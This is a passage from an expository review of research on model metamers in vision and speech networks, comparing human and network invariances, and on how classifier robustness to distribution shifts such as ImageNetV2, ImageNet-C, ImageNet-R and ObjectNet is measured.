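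Another possible explanation for the unrecognizable metamers was texture bias, a tendency to follow surface pattern instead of outline. Stylized ImageNet reduces this bias by repainting each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the category. A ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on these pictures produced metamers as unrecognizable as those of the ordinary versions, so making a network rely more on shape is not enough to make its metamers recognizable.

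### Adversarial training

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize. Feather and colleagues tested three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and two of AlexNet, with 20 participants for each architecture. As a control, they trained other copies on images with random alterations of the same size. People recognized the metamers of all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of the ordinary networks. Training with random alterations gave no such benefit, so the alterations have to be ones that would change the network's answer.

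The adversarially trained networks, whose metamers people recognized more easily, labelled ordinary photographs much less accurately than the standard networks did. The standard ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while its adversarially trained versions labelled between 47.9% and 62.4% correctly. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 41.9% in one adversarially trained version and 29.7% in the other.

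Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognize than photographs in every version. Having only 16 icons to choose from also raises people's scores, because a vague shape can be enough to rule out most of the options. For instance, someone who can make out four legs only has to choose among a few animals and perhaps the chair.

Recognizability also varies widely between images, which the average doesn't show. In a separate experiment, 40 people judged about 100 images in each of four conditions, including metamers from the final stage of an adversarially trained AlexNet. The team used half of the participants' answers to pick the 50 most and the 50 least recognizable metamers, and the other half of the participants also found the first group easier to recognize. Some metamers were recognized by everyone and others by no one. Adversarial training thus seems to make a network's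 late stages preserve the information people need to recognize some photographs but not others.

Results were similar for two networks trained to identify which of 793 words was spoken. Their late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and people could rarely make out the word. Adversarial training also made these metamers easier to recognize, particularly when it altered the output of a simulated inner ear instead of the sound wave.

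### Smoothing the images

Ordinary networks' metamers contain a lot of fine-grained noise, so perhaps people could recognize them if the procedure simply produced smoother images. Researchers who make pictures of what a network responds to often do this by adding penalties, or regularizers, to the formula. Feather and colleagues tried it on a standard AlexNet with a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels and another for extreme pixel values:

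L = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A′‖ + λ₁ × (roughness) + λ₂ × (extreme values)

The roughness term adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty. The team chose settings that favoured recognition, and tried a larger step size because the default left the images rather grey.

The penalties made the metamers easier to recognize, but they were still harder to recognize than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet, and much harder than photographs. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first tested stage passed the checks.

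Even if people had recognized all the images made with these penalties, the result would have been hard to interpret. The penalties build in the researchers' knowledge that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the images would have been recognizable partly because of the penalties and not just the network. The test is meant to find out what the network itself preserves, so the main procedure leaves the penalties out.

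### What metamer recognition does not track

Feather and colleagues compared metamer recognition with several existing measures. If people could recognize the metamers of every model that did well on one of these measures, researchers could use it in place of metamer experiments. The correlations below are rank correlations, which equal 1 if the models rank in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. All use metamers from the final stage.

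| Measure | Models compared | Correlation with metamer recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 26, with and without adversarial training | 0.73 |
| Adversarial robustness | 25, all adversarially trained | 0.31, not significant |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 26 | −0.16, not significant |
| Agreement with people's errors | 26 | −0.17, not significant |

The correlation of 0.73 between robustness and metamer recognizability mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Adversarially trained models are more robust and have more recognizable metamers than the others, so combining the groups produces a correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. Adversarial training does make metamers more recognizable, but the much lower correlation among adversarially trained models suggests that the robustness itself isn't the reason.

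The correlation of 0.31 is weaker evidence for this than it may appear. With only 25 models, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A more direct comparison used two modified versions of AlexNet with similar robustness.

The first, LowpassAlexNet, blurs its grids of activations before shrinking them, which reduces an error called aliasing. Networks shrink these grids repeatedly, for example by keeping only every second value. Without the blurring, a fine pattern can turn into a false coarse one, like the wavy bands that a striped shirt sometimes produces on television. The second, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters, modelled on the primary visual cortex, that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations. It also adds random noise to the filters' output during training.

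Feather and colleagues matched the two models' ordinary accuracy by using a copy of LowpassAlexNet from partway through training, which scored 47.6% on ImageNet against 47.8% for VOneAlexNet. The two models were about equally robust to standard adversarial examples, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But the 20 participants recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. VOneAlexNet was more robust to two other kinds of attack, including fooling images, even though its metamers were less recognizable.

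LowpassAlexNet's advantage was largest at intermediate stages, and the final stages improved little. Aliasing therefore seems to cause some of the unrecognizable metamers in the middle of the network, but those near the end seem to have another cause. The comparison is also an example of the separation described in the previous section, since two equally robust models can have very different metamers.

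One of the two measures that use unfamiliar images is accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression. The other is error consistency on the altered images from the 2021 version of the 16-way task. Error consistency is how far a model and a person get the same images right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Neither measure predicted whether people could recognize a model's metamers.

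These correlations are also imprecise, and many of the 26 models are variants of ResNet-50 or AlexNet, so they are not independent cases. But the results for the five models trained on larger datasets are consistent with the correlations. More data usually improves performance on unfamiliar images, yet the late-stage metamers of all five models were close to unrecognizable.

Neuroscientists often judge a model of vision by how well its activations predict brain activity. Brain-Score, a widely used set of such tests, mostly fits a weighted sum of a model's activations to recordings from macaque neurons, then checks the predictions on new images. The five networks in Feather and colleagues' first experiment ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a Brain-Score benchmark at the time. People could barely recognize the late-stage metamers of any of the five.

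A fuller comparison covered 26 models and four visual areas, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognizing objects. For each area, the team took the stage of each model that best predicted the neurons' responses, and correlated the accuracy of those predictions with how often people recognized metamers from that stage. The correlations were modest for the two later areas, and none was significant after correction for testing four areas. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain this, at least for the inferior temporal cortex, where the data were reliable enough to show a correlation of up to about 0.92.

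The models had fairly similar brain scores, but the recognizability of their metamers varied widely. Two models can predict a neuron's response to the same test pictures equally well and still differ in which other pictures they treat as equivalent. The Brain-Score tests use the same fixed set of pictures for every model, whereas the metamer procedure generates new pictures from the model being tested, so it can reveal differences that the fixed set misses.

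## What unrecognisable metamers prove

People usually can't recognize the late-stage metamers of ordinary networks. To conclude from this that the networks are poor models of human vision, we need an argument with several steps:

1. A faithful model of human recognition shares people's invariances.
2. If a model shares people's invariances, people recognize its metamers.
3. People do not recognize the late-stage metamers of current networks.
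4. Therefore, current networks are not faithful models of human recognition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics can either reject a premise or accept the conclusion and argue that it means less than it seems to.

### What a faithful model has to share

Feather and colleagues call recognisable metamers a necessary condition for a faithful model. The condition requires that a model have no invariances that people lack, but they note that the model could still lack many human invariances. For example, a network that merely copied its input would meet the condition but couldn't recognise anything.

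Passing the metamer test therefore means little unless the model can do the task. Feather and colleagues also suggest using the stricter test from colour research to distinguish models that share some human invariances from those that pass because they discard very little information.

Networks trained to recognize objects or speech, or to locate sounds, often closely match human judgements of natural images and sounds. Researchers who only want to predict those judgements can reject the argument's first premise. Feather and colleagues give a reason to expect networks to agree with people on natural images and sounds but diverge on others. Current networks have so many adjustable weights that many different functions fit the training data equally well, and training picks one of them. This is a reasonable defence of using a network for prediction, but it doesn't help anyone who uses one to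 explain how people recognize things, because an explanation should also hold for images it wasn't fitted to.

The brain might also recognize objects without making its responses invariant. It could represent an object's identity and pose along separate directions, so that later areas can use either one and ignore the other. Feather and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for the unrecognizable metamers. On this explanation, the networks fail because they discard information that the brain keeps but can ignore.

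### Why a match should matter to people

The second premise relies on the fact that images that match at one stage also match at later ones. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* applies this to the visual areas of the brain. So if people's recognition depended entirely on a stage like the network's, they would see the same object in a metamer and its photograph.

An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network's late stage can't account for human recognition by itself, but the brain may contain a similar stage and also use other information. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing. There is considerable evidence that people use statistics of a sound averaged over time, yet metamers made by matching those statistics are not recognisable as speech. The brain can compute these statistics and still need other information to recognise words.

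### Whether the search finds unusual metamers

The metamer procedure starts from noise, so it may favour noisy images. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly. They argue that uneven sampling could distort comparisons between models but can't explain the failure itself. They are right, because a faithful model should have no unrecognisable metamers, however rare. But the recognition rate depends on which metamers the search tends to find, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that people would recognise 10% of all the network's metamers. The full set always includes some recognisable images, including the original photograph.

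A very different search offers a check. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch and Squeeze, which looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one stage while keeping the response of a single later unit the same. In the main experiments, that unit was the output for one category, such as "cup". If a is the list of activations at the chosen stage and u is the unit's response, the method tries to do two things at once:

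- make ‖a − a_ref‖ as large as possible (stretch);
- make |u − u_ref| as small as possible (squeeze).

An image generator trained on natural pictures turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. An evolutionary algorithm produces 50 such lists per round for up to 500 rounds, so the method doesn't need gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the result. One candidate ranks above another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one, so the researchers don't have to decide how much stretching is worth a given loss of response.

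Stretching the pixels mostly changed the images' brightness and contrast, stretching a middle stage changed their texture and colour, and stretching a late stage tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

In an online experiment, 25 people saw such images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognized images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those from a standard one. Recognition fell as the stretched stage got deeper in the adversarially trained network, whereas people did best on images from the late stage of the standard network.

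Tausani and colleagues also made metamers from the same 120 photographs and tested other networks on both kinds of image. The table shows the accuracy of six adversarially trained networks, whose results on the stretched images correlated strongly with people's. Random guessing would be 8.3% accurate.

| Source network and stage | Metamers matched at this stage | Images stretched at this stage |
|---|---|---|
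| Standard, pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard, middle | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Standard, late | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained, middle | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Adversarially trained, late | 99.0% | 88.8% |

For the standard network, the two columns show opposite trends, which the paper presents as a contrast between the methods. Much of this contrast comes from what "late" means in each. A late-stage metamer has to match at the late stage but can differ anywhere before it, while a late-stretched image has to differ at the late stage, so it mainly shows what the last few steps of the network ignore. The closest counterpart to a late-stage metamer is an image stretched in its pixels, because it can differ in anything the network discards between the pixels and the output. The two methods largely agree when compared this way, with other networks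 recognizing only 22.4% of the pixel-stretched images and 12.1% of the late-stage metamers.

This strengthens the third premise. The generator biases every image towards natural pictures, and the search doesn't follow gradients, yet it still finds images that keep a standard network's response and that observers rarely recognize. The more recognizable late-stretched images are harder to interpret, because some of their recognizability may come from the generator rather than the network. The method also preserves the response of only one output unit, often imperfectly, whereas a metamer has to preserve the responses of a whole stage. In one test on the adversarially trained network, the unit's response fell by 34% on average.

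The metamers in this comparison may also be poorly matched to their photographs. At the late stage of the standard network, their average distance from the photographs was 357, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart. A good match should be far closer, so either the matching largely failed or the team measured the distance at a different point from the one it had matched. The figures for the standard network's metamers agree with the earlier results of Feather and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence than figures from a well-matched set would be.

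### Other networks fail too

If training on ImageNet gave all networks the same invariances that humans lack, networks would recognize each other's metamers but people would not. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each model's metamers to all the other models, usually 28 or 29, and averaging their accuracy.

The other models generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50 or from networks trained without labels. They recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks much more often. They also recognized metamers from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet, the network with reduced aliasing, more often than those from the ordinary AlexNet.

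On metamers from 219 stages of the vision models, the other models' average accuracy closely tracked people's. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because early-stage metamers look like the photograph and any competent observer can recognize them. Comparing types of training at the same depth is more informative, and there too people and networks were more accurate on the same metamers.

These results suggest that many of the invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning specific to one network. Two networks can both learn to ignore a dog's position because the task requires it, while each also ignores its own set of other changes that never mattered in training. The metamer search can make any of those changes, and the resulting image is unrecognisable to an observer that doesn't ignore them too.

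Adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognizable to other networks as well as to people. Feather and colleagues conclude that it removes some of the network's idiosyncratic invariances. If it had instead replaced them with more human invariances that other networks lacked, those networks would not have recognized the new metamers any better.

### Matching several networks at once

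If each network has its own invariances, an image that matches a photograph in several networks should be easier to recognize. A change that doesn't affect one network's activations will usually disturb another's, so the search can't make it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this with groups of three or four networks. The procedure adjusted the image for ten steps to match one network, then moved on to the next, cycling through the group for a total of 40,000 steps. The researchers matched stages at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then tested the images on roughly 25 networks outside the group.

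The prediction held for convolutional networks. A group of ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 produced late-stage metamers with visible objects, and so did a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks. The paper reports that other networks recognized 41.9% of late-stage metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of its earlier experiments. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognizable, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from a better search.

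This result did not hold for vision transformers. Groups of standard transformers produced late-stage metamers that looked unnatural and that other networks couldn't recognize. Adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked very natural, but other networks still recognized them poorly. The authors suggest that transformers preserve the overall look of an image while losing details that other networks need. Alternatively, the transformers in the group may share invariances that adding more transformers would not rule out.

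The study had no human participants, so its claims about what people can recognize rest on the researchers' own impressions, other networks and automatic measures of image quality. A human experiment would be most useful for the natural-looking transformer metamers, because people might recognize images that networks don't. The average for early-stage metamers was only 47.7%, although early metamers of a single network are usually close copies of the photograph. Matching several networks in turn may therefore produce images that match none of them very well.

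Even with a perfect result, each network would still put all of its own unrecognizable metamers in the same class as the original images, and only the group as a whole would behave more like a person.

### Whether people have private invariances

Perhaps every person has idiosyncratic invariances too. There might be a patch of static that only you would see as a dog. If so, we may fail to recognise a network's metamers for the same reason we would fail to recognise another person's. Researchers can't test people for this as they test networks, because generating metamers this way would require access to every activation and connection of a brain.

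Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed many of the idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need so many. This doesn't show that human vision lacks them.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four adversarially trained networks with individual people. They made 1,008 controversial stimuli, images to which two networks confidently give different labels. Like Tausani and colleagues, they searched for these images with an image generator and an evolutionary algorithm. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

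On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks disagreed on every image and people had to side with one of them, but the experiment does show that none of the four stood out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85% on the images that targeted it.

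Each of the four networks did better on images made from the other three, agreeing with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. This again suggests that many of the failures were specific to one network. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 networks that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. By that measure, the networks differed from people more than people differed from each other.

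The comparison still favours people, because the researchers selected images on which networks disagreed. The recognition gap had the same problem, since people had chosen the crops. If someone could generate images on which two particular people disagreed, people in general might also agree less. Reznik and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether individual people have such weaknesses.

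### Measuring human metamers directly

*MAME* gets closer to sampling a person's metamers by using their answers to guide the search. In each trial, a participant sees a photograph and an altered version in random order, then sees one of them again and says which it was. After two correct answers in a row, the next alteration is smaller, and after a mistake it is larger. The alterations settle near the size at which the person answers correctly 70.7% of the time.

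A network only supplies the directions in which to alter the image. The team used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and summarized its activations at three stages with Gram matrices. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k, the matrix contains

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

for every pair of filters. This records which features occur together but not where they are. From 1,000 photographs, the team extracted three main directions of variation for each stage and explored each one both ways. Eight people took part over two days, looking at a central point while the images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the side.

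People were least sensitive to changes in the earliest stage. With images 4 degrees from the centre, the average threshold was 50.7 for the first stage, 0.51 for the middle and 0.17 for the last, in units of the typical variation between photographs. These units aren't fully comparable across stages, but four measures of how much the image itself had changed showed the same overall pattern. The paper concludes that the network's early features match human vision less well than its late ones.

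This is compatible with the metamer results, in which the early stages do best, because the two experiments measure opposite failures. MAME measures how far a feature that the network registers has to change before people notice, so it detects where the network is too sensitive, while model metamers detect where it is too invariant. An early stage can preserve nearly everything in a photograph and still respond strongly to differences that people don't see.

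MAME provides limited evidence about private invariances, those particular to one person. Participants' thresholds were broadly similar, with standard deviations of 10 to 20% of the average. But the method explores only a few directions around a photograph, so it would never reach an image far from the photograph, such as a patch of static that one person sees as a dog.

Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, studied images that differ more from the original. Their program, MetamerGen, generates a new scene from a blurred version of a photograph and sharp details from the places where a viewer looked. Forty-five people viewed scenes freely, waited five seconds, and then saw either the original or a generated scene for 200 milliseconds. They judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same as the original. Another 12 people saw scenes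 generated with sharp details from random places and judged 27.7% of them to be the same, which was not a significant difference.

These scenes can differ from the original in ways that would be obvious side by side, so the result partly reflects what people remember. It shows that researchers don't need access to brain activity to make images that a person accepts as the same. But the images have to look like plausible scenes, which again excludes the static that the objection is about. Humans may still have private invariances, but these experiments give no direct evidence for them.

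### Whether it matters to an engineer

A camera is very unlikely to record a late-stage metamer by accident, so an engineer who needs a classifier to work on ordinary photographs can accept the argument and still use the network. Even for blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, how well people recognised a model's metamers did not predict how well the model would do.

The problem matters in practice when a program searches for images or sounds that produce a desired response in a network. Feather and colleagues mention signal enhancement, in which a program might adjust a noisy recording until a speech network responds as it would to clean speech. If the network has invariances that people lack, the program can produce that response with a recording that still sounds bad to people. Any system that uses a network's activations to judge quality has the same weakness.

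Metamers also limit what a security monitor can detect. A monitor that reads only the matched stage or later ones receives almost the same numbers for a metamer and its photograph. It would have to examine earlier stages or the image itself to tell them apart.

Developers can look for such problems inexpensively by showing a model's metamers to several other networks before paying for a human experiment, since those networks' accuracy predicts people's fairly well. The natural-looking metamers from transformers are a reason to include different kinds of network and to confirm the results with people.

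## Whether robustness is one property or many

Unlike metamers, blurred photographs, drawings and streets in unfamiliar countries will come up in a classifier's everyday use. A model is robust to a change of this kind if its accuracy drops little on the changed images. Researchers often treat robustness as a single quality that models have to different degrees. If they are right, one difficult test set is enough to find the most robust model, and a training method that helps on that set should help on others too.

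### A second ImageNet test set

Some of the best evidence for the single-property view comes from an experiment that tried to keep the kind of image the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They collected candidates from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 images for a given class and selected the ones that belonged to it. The team then drew ten photographs per class, 10,000 in all, to make a new test set called ImageNetV2. They matched it to the original test set by selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image.

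Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Overfitting was an obvious suspect, because researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the old test set. But the newest models had had the most tuning, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The models also kept almost the same order, and a straight line predicted their new accuracy well:

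new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues sketched how a single underlying quality could produce this pattern. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on that set is

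Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

With σ = 1, a model with a skill of 1.5 scores 86% when the average difficulty is 0 and 76% when it is 0.5. A model with a skill of 0.5 falls from 64% to 50%. The weaker model loses more, as AlexNet did, but their order never changes because accuracy always rises with skill. Recht and colleagues meant this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it still provides a useful test. If robustness is one property, models should rank in the same order on every test set, apart from sampling error.

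### How much of the drop was selection

Recht and colleagues also showed how much accuracy depends on which photographs pass the filter. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked the labels by hand. On the set limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, models lost 3.2 points on average, compared with 11.8 on the matched set. On the set of the ten most frequently selected images per class, they gained 2.1 points.

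Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency depends partly on luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, their records match those of the trick coins, but they are still fair coins. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many mediocre images, so a candidate's high measured frequency was often due to luck. The original test images had already passed a filter, so their high frequencies were more trustworthy.

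When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image, the original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. They estimate that this mismatch explains 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

A later study, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), attributes the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to the labels. It found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 photographs have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but the usual scoring counts only one of them as correct. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. When models had to find all the valid labels, the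 drop was 0 to 6 points.

This correction may go too far. The extra labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects, and if the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted labels more readily, that alone would shrink the gap. An earlier study that labelled 1,000 images from each set found much closer shares of images with more than one label, 30.0% and 34.4%. The strictest measure also gives rare images with many labels as much weight as the far more common images with one, so its points are not comparable with ordinary accuracy points.

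Most of the original drop seems to come from harder or more ambiguous photographs, so the 11 to 14 points are not a good measure of how badly classifiers cope with new images. But none of these corrections explains the near-perfect linear relationship between old and new accuracy, which supports the view that robustness is one property.

### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images this well, a high score on the shifted images may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the predicted score from the actual one:

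ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on shifted images expected from a standard model with the same acc₁. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ minus β(acc₁). Taori and colleagues rescaled the accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, then estimated β by fitting a line to the results of models trained only on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness.

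Suppose model A scores 70% on the old photographs and 60% on the new ones, and model B scores 80% and 68%. The simpler line for ImageNetV2 predicts 57.5% for A and 68.6% for B on the new photographs, so A's effective robustness is +2.5 points and B's is −0.6. B is still better at labelling the new photographs, but A's accuracy fell less than the line predicts.

A method can raise ρ while making a model less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images, if ordinary accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, or τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5 points, so on average they labelled those frames less accurately than the ordinary network did.

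The team tested 204 models under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, nearly all of them lay on or near the line, including those trained specifically for robustness. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, but the benefit was small and unreliable. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google was 0.2 points below it.

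### Three harder test sets

ImageNetV2 is a mild shift. Researchers have also built deliberately difficult test sets, three of which appear throughout this literature.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Each corruption comes at five severities. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives the formula for the corruption error:

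CE = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions and is usually written as a percentage. If a network averages 60% error on blurred images and AlexNet averages 80%, the network's corruption error for blur is 75. A score above 100 means the network does worse than AlexNet. A second version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that the corruption adds. ResNets do better than AlexNet on the first score but worse on the second. Whether classifiers became more robust between 2012 and 2015 therefore depends on which score one uses.

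ImageNet-A contains only unaltered photographs, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The set is therefore especially hard for ResNet-50, just as the rotated objects chosen from EfficientNet's failures are especially hard for EfficientNet. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects a model's similarity to ResNet-50.

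ObjectNet consists of new photographs of objects, with pose, background and viewpoint deliberately varied. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Models lose much more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2, but ordinary accuracy still predicts their ObjectNet scores well.

### Four new datasets

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues challenged the view that robustness is a single property. They argued that researchers disagreed about what makes models robust because each group relied on a favourite test set, and because existing sets varied the location, camera, date and much else at once. They built four new test sets.

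ImageNet-R (ImageNet-Renditions) has 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, in forms such as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so its training set contains few of them. The ImageNet-R team searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", crowd workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked them again. The team also added line drawings from the existing ImageNet-Sketch dataset. It avoided classes that are hard to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so a wrong answer is usually a bad mistake.

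StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of businesses cropped from Google StreetView, in 20 classes such as bakery, bank and car wash. The training set has 200,000 images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set matches these conditions. Each of the others changes one condition, using images taken with an older camera, in 2017, in 2018, or in France.

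DeepFashion Remixed applies the same idea to photographs of clothes. Its 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of its eight test sets changes one of these properties. Models are scored by mean average precision, from 0 to 100, where higher is better, because a picture can contain several garments.

Real Blurry Images is the smallest dataset. The team searched Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. It was meant to test whether the artificial blur in ImageNet-C is a good substitute for real blur.

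### Four hypotheses and a new method

Hendrycks and colleagues used these datasets to test four ideas about what makes a model more robust:

- larger models, such as a ResNet with 152 layers instead of 50;
- self-attention, in the form of extra modules added to a convolutional network;
- diverse data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its photographs as well as the originals;
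- pretraining on a larger dataset before the final training on ImageNet.

For augmentation, they compared their own method with several existing ones. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random number close to one. Style transfer repaints images, as was done to make Stylized ImageNet. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours.

Their new method, DeepAugment, alters images by damaging a network that processes them. It starts from a network that returns nearly the same image it receives, such as one trained for compression or for sharpening small pictures. Before a photograph goes through, the program picks random changes from a list and applies them to the network's weights, such as setting some to zero or reversing their sign. It makes similar changes to the activations at random layers. The output still shows the same object, but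 with strange colours, smears or textures. The team ran the whole training set through two such networks and trained the classifier on the originals and both sets of distorted copies.

The image-processing network doesn't have to be trained. A variant that used a small network with random weights had an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the 57.8% with the two trained networks. The variety of the distortions therefore seems to matter more than what the trained networks had learned.

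### Results on ImageNet and its variants

The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 with each change, except in the ImageNet-C column, which gives the mCE. Lower is better in every column. "Ordinary" means ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

| Model | Ordinary | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 97.8 |
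| Pretraining, 14 million images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 | 88.6 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 93.1 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 71.6 | 98.3 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 98.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 96.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-152 instead | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 93.9 |

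The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together lowers the error on renditions to 53.2% and leaves the error on photographs almost unchanged. Ten times as much labelled training data lowers the error on renditions by only about one percentage point.

The order of the methods also changes from one column to the next. On renditions, style transfer beats pretraining by 4.3 points, but pretraining is better on corrupted and blurred photographs. On ImageNet-A, pretraining helps more than any other change in the table, and style transfer doesn't help. In Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, the order of two networks can't reverse like this. ImageNet-A is questionable evidence because of how its images were chosen, but the reversal between renditions and corruptions doesn't depend on it.

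The same pattern is stronger in ResNeXt-101, a larger and wider relative of ResNet. Its mCE on ImageNet-C was 51.7 after pretraining on a billion Instagram images, and 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix instead. On ImageNet-R the Instagram version did much better, with an error of 24.2% against 47.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count this as a success for pretraining, because Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions, so such images may not have been new to the model.

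### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse model

The gap between a network's ordinary error and its error on shifted images can be a misleading measure of robustness, because it can shrink when the network gets worse on both. On ImageNet-R, the gap is 56.0 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 43.5 for the adversarially trained one, the smallest in the table. But the adversarially trained network gets 25.1% of the photographs wrong, 17.2 points more than the ordinary one, and 68.6% of the renditions, 4.7 points more.

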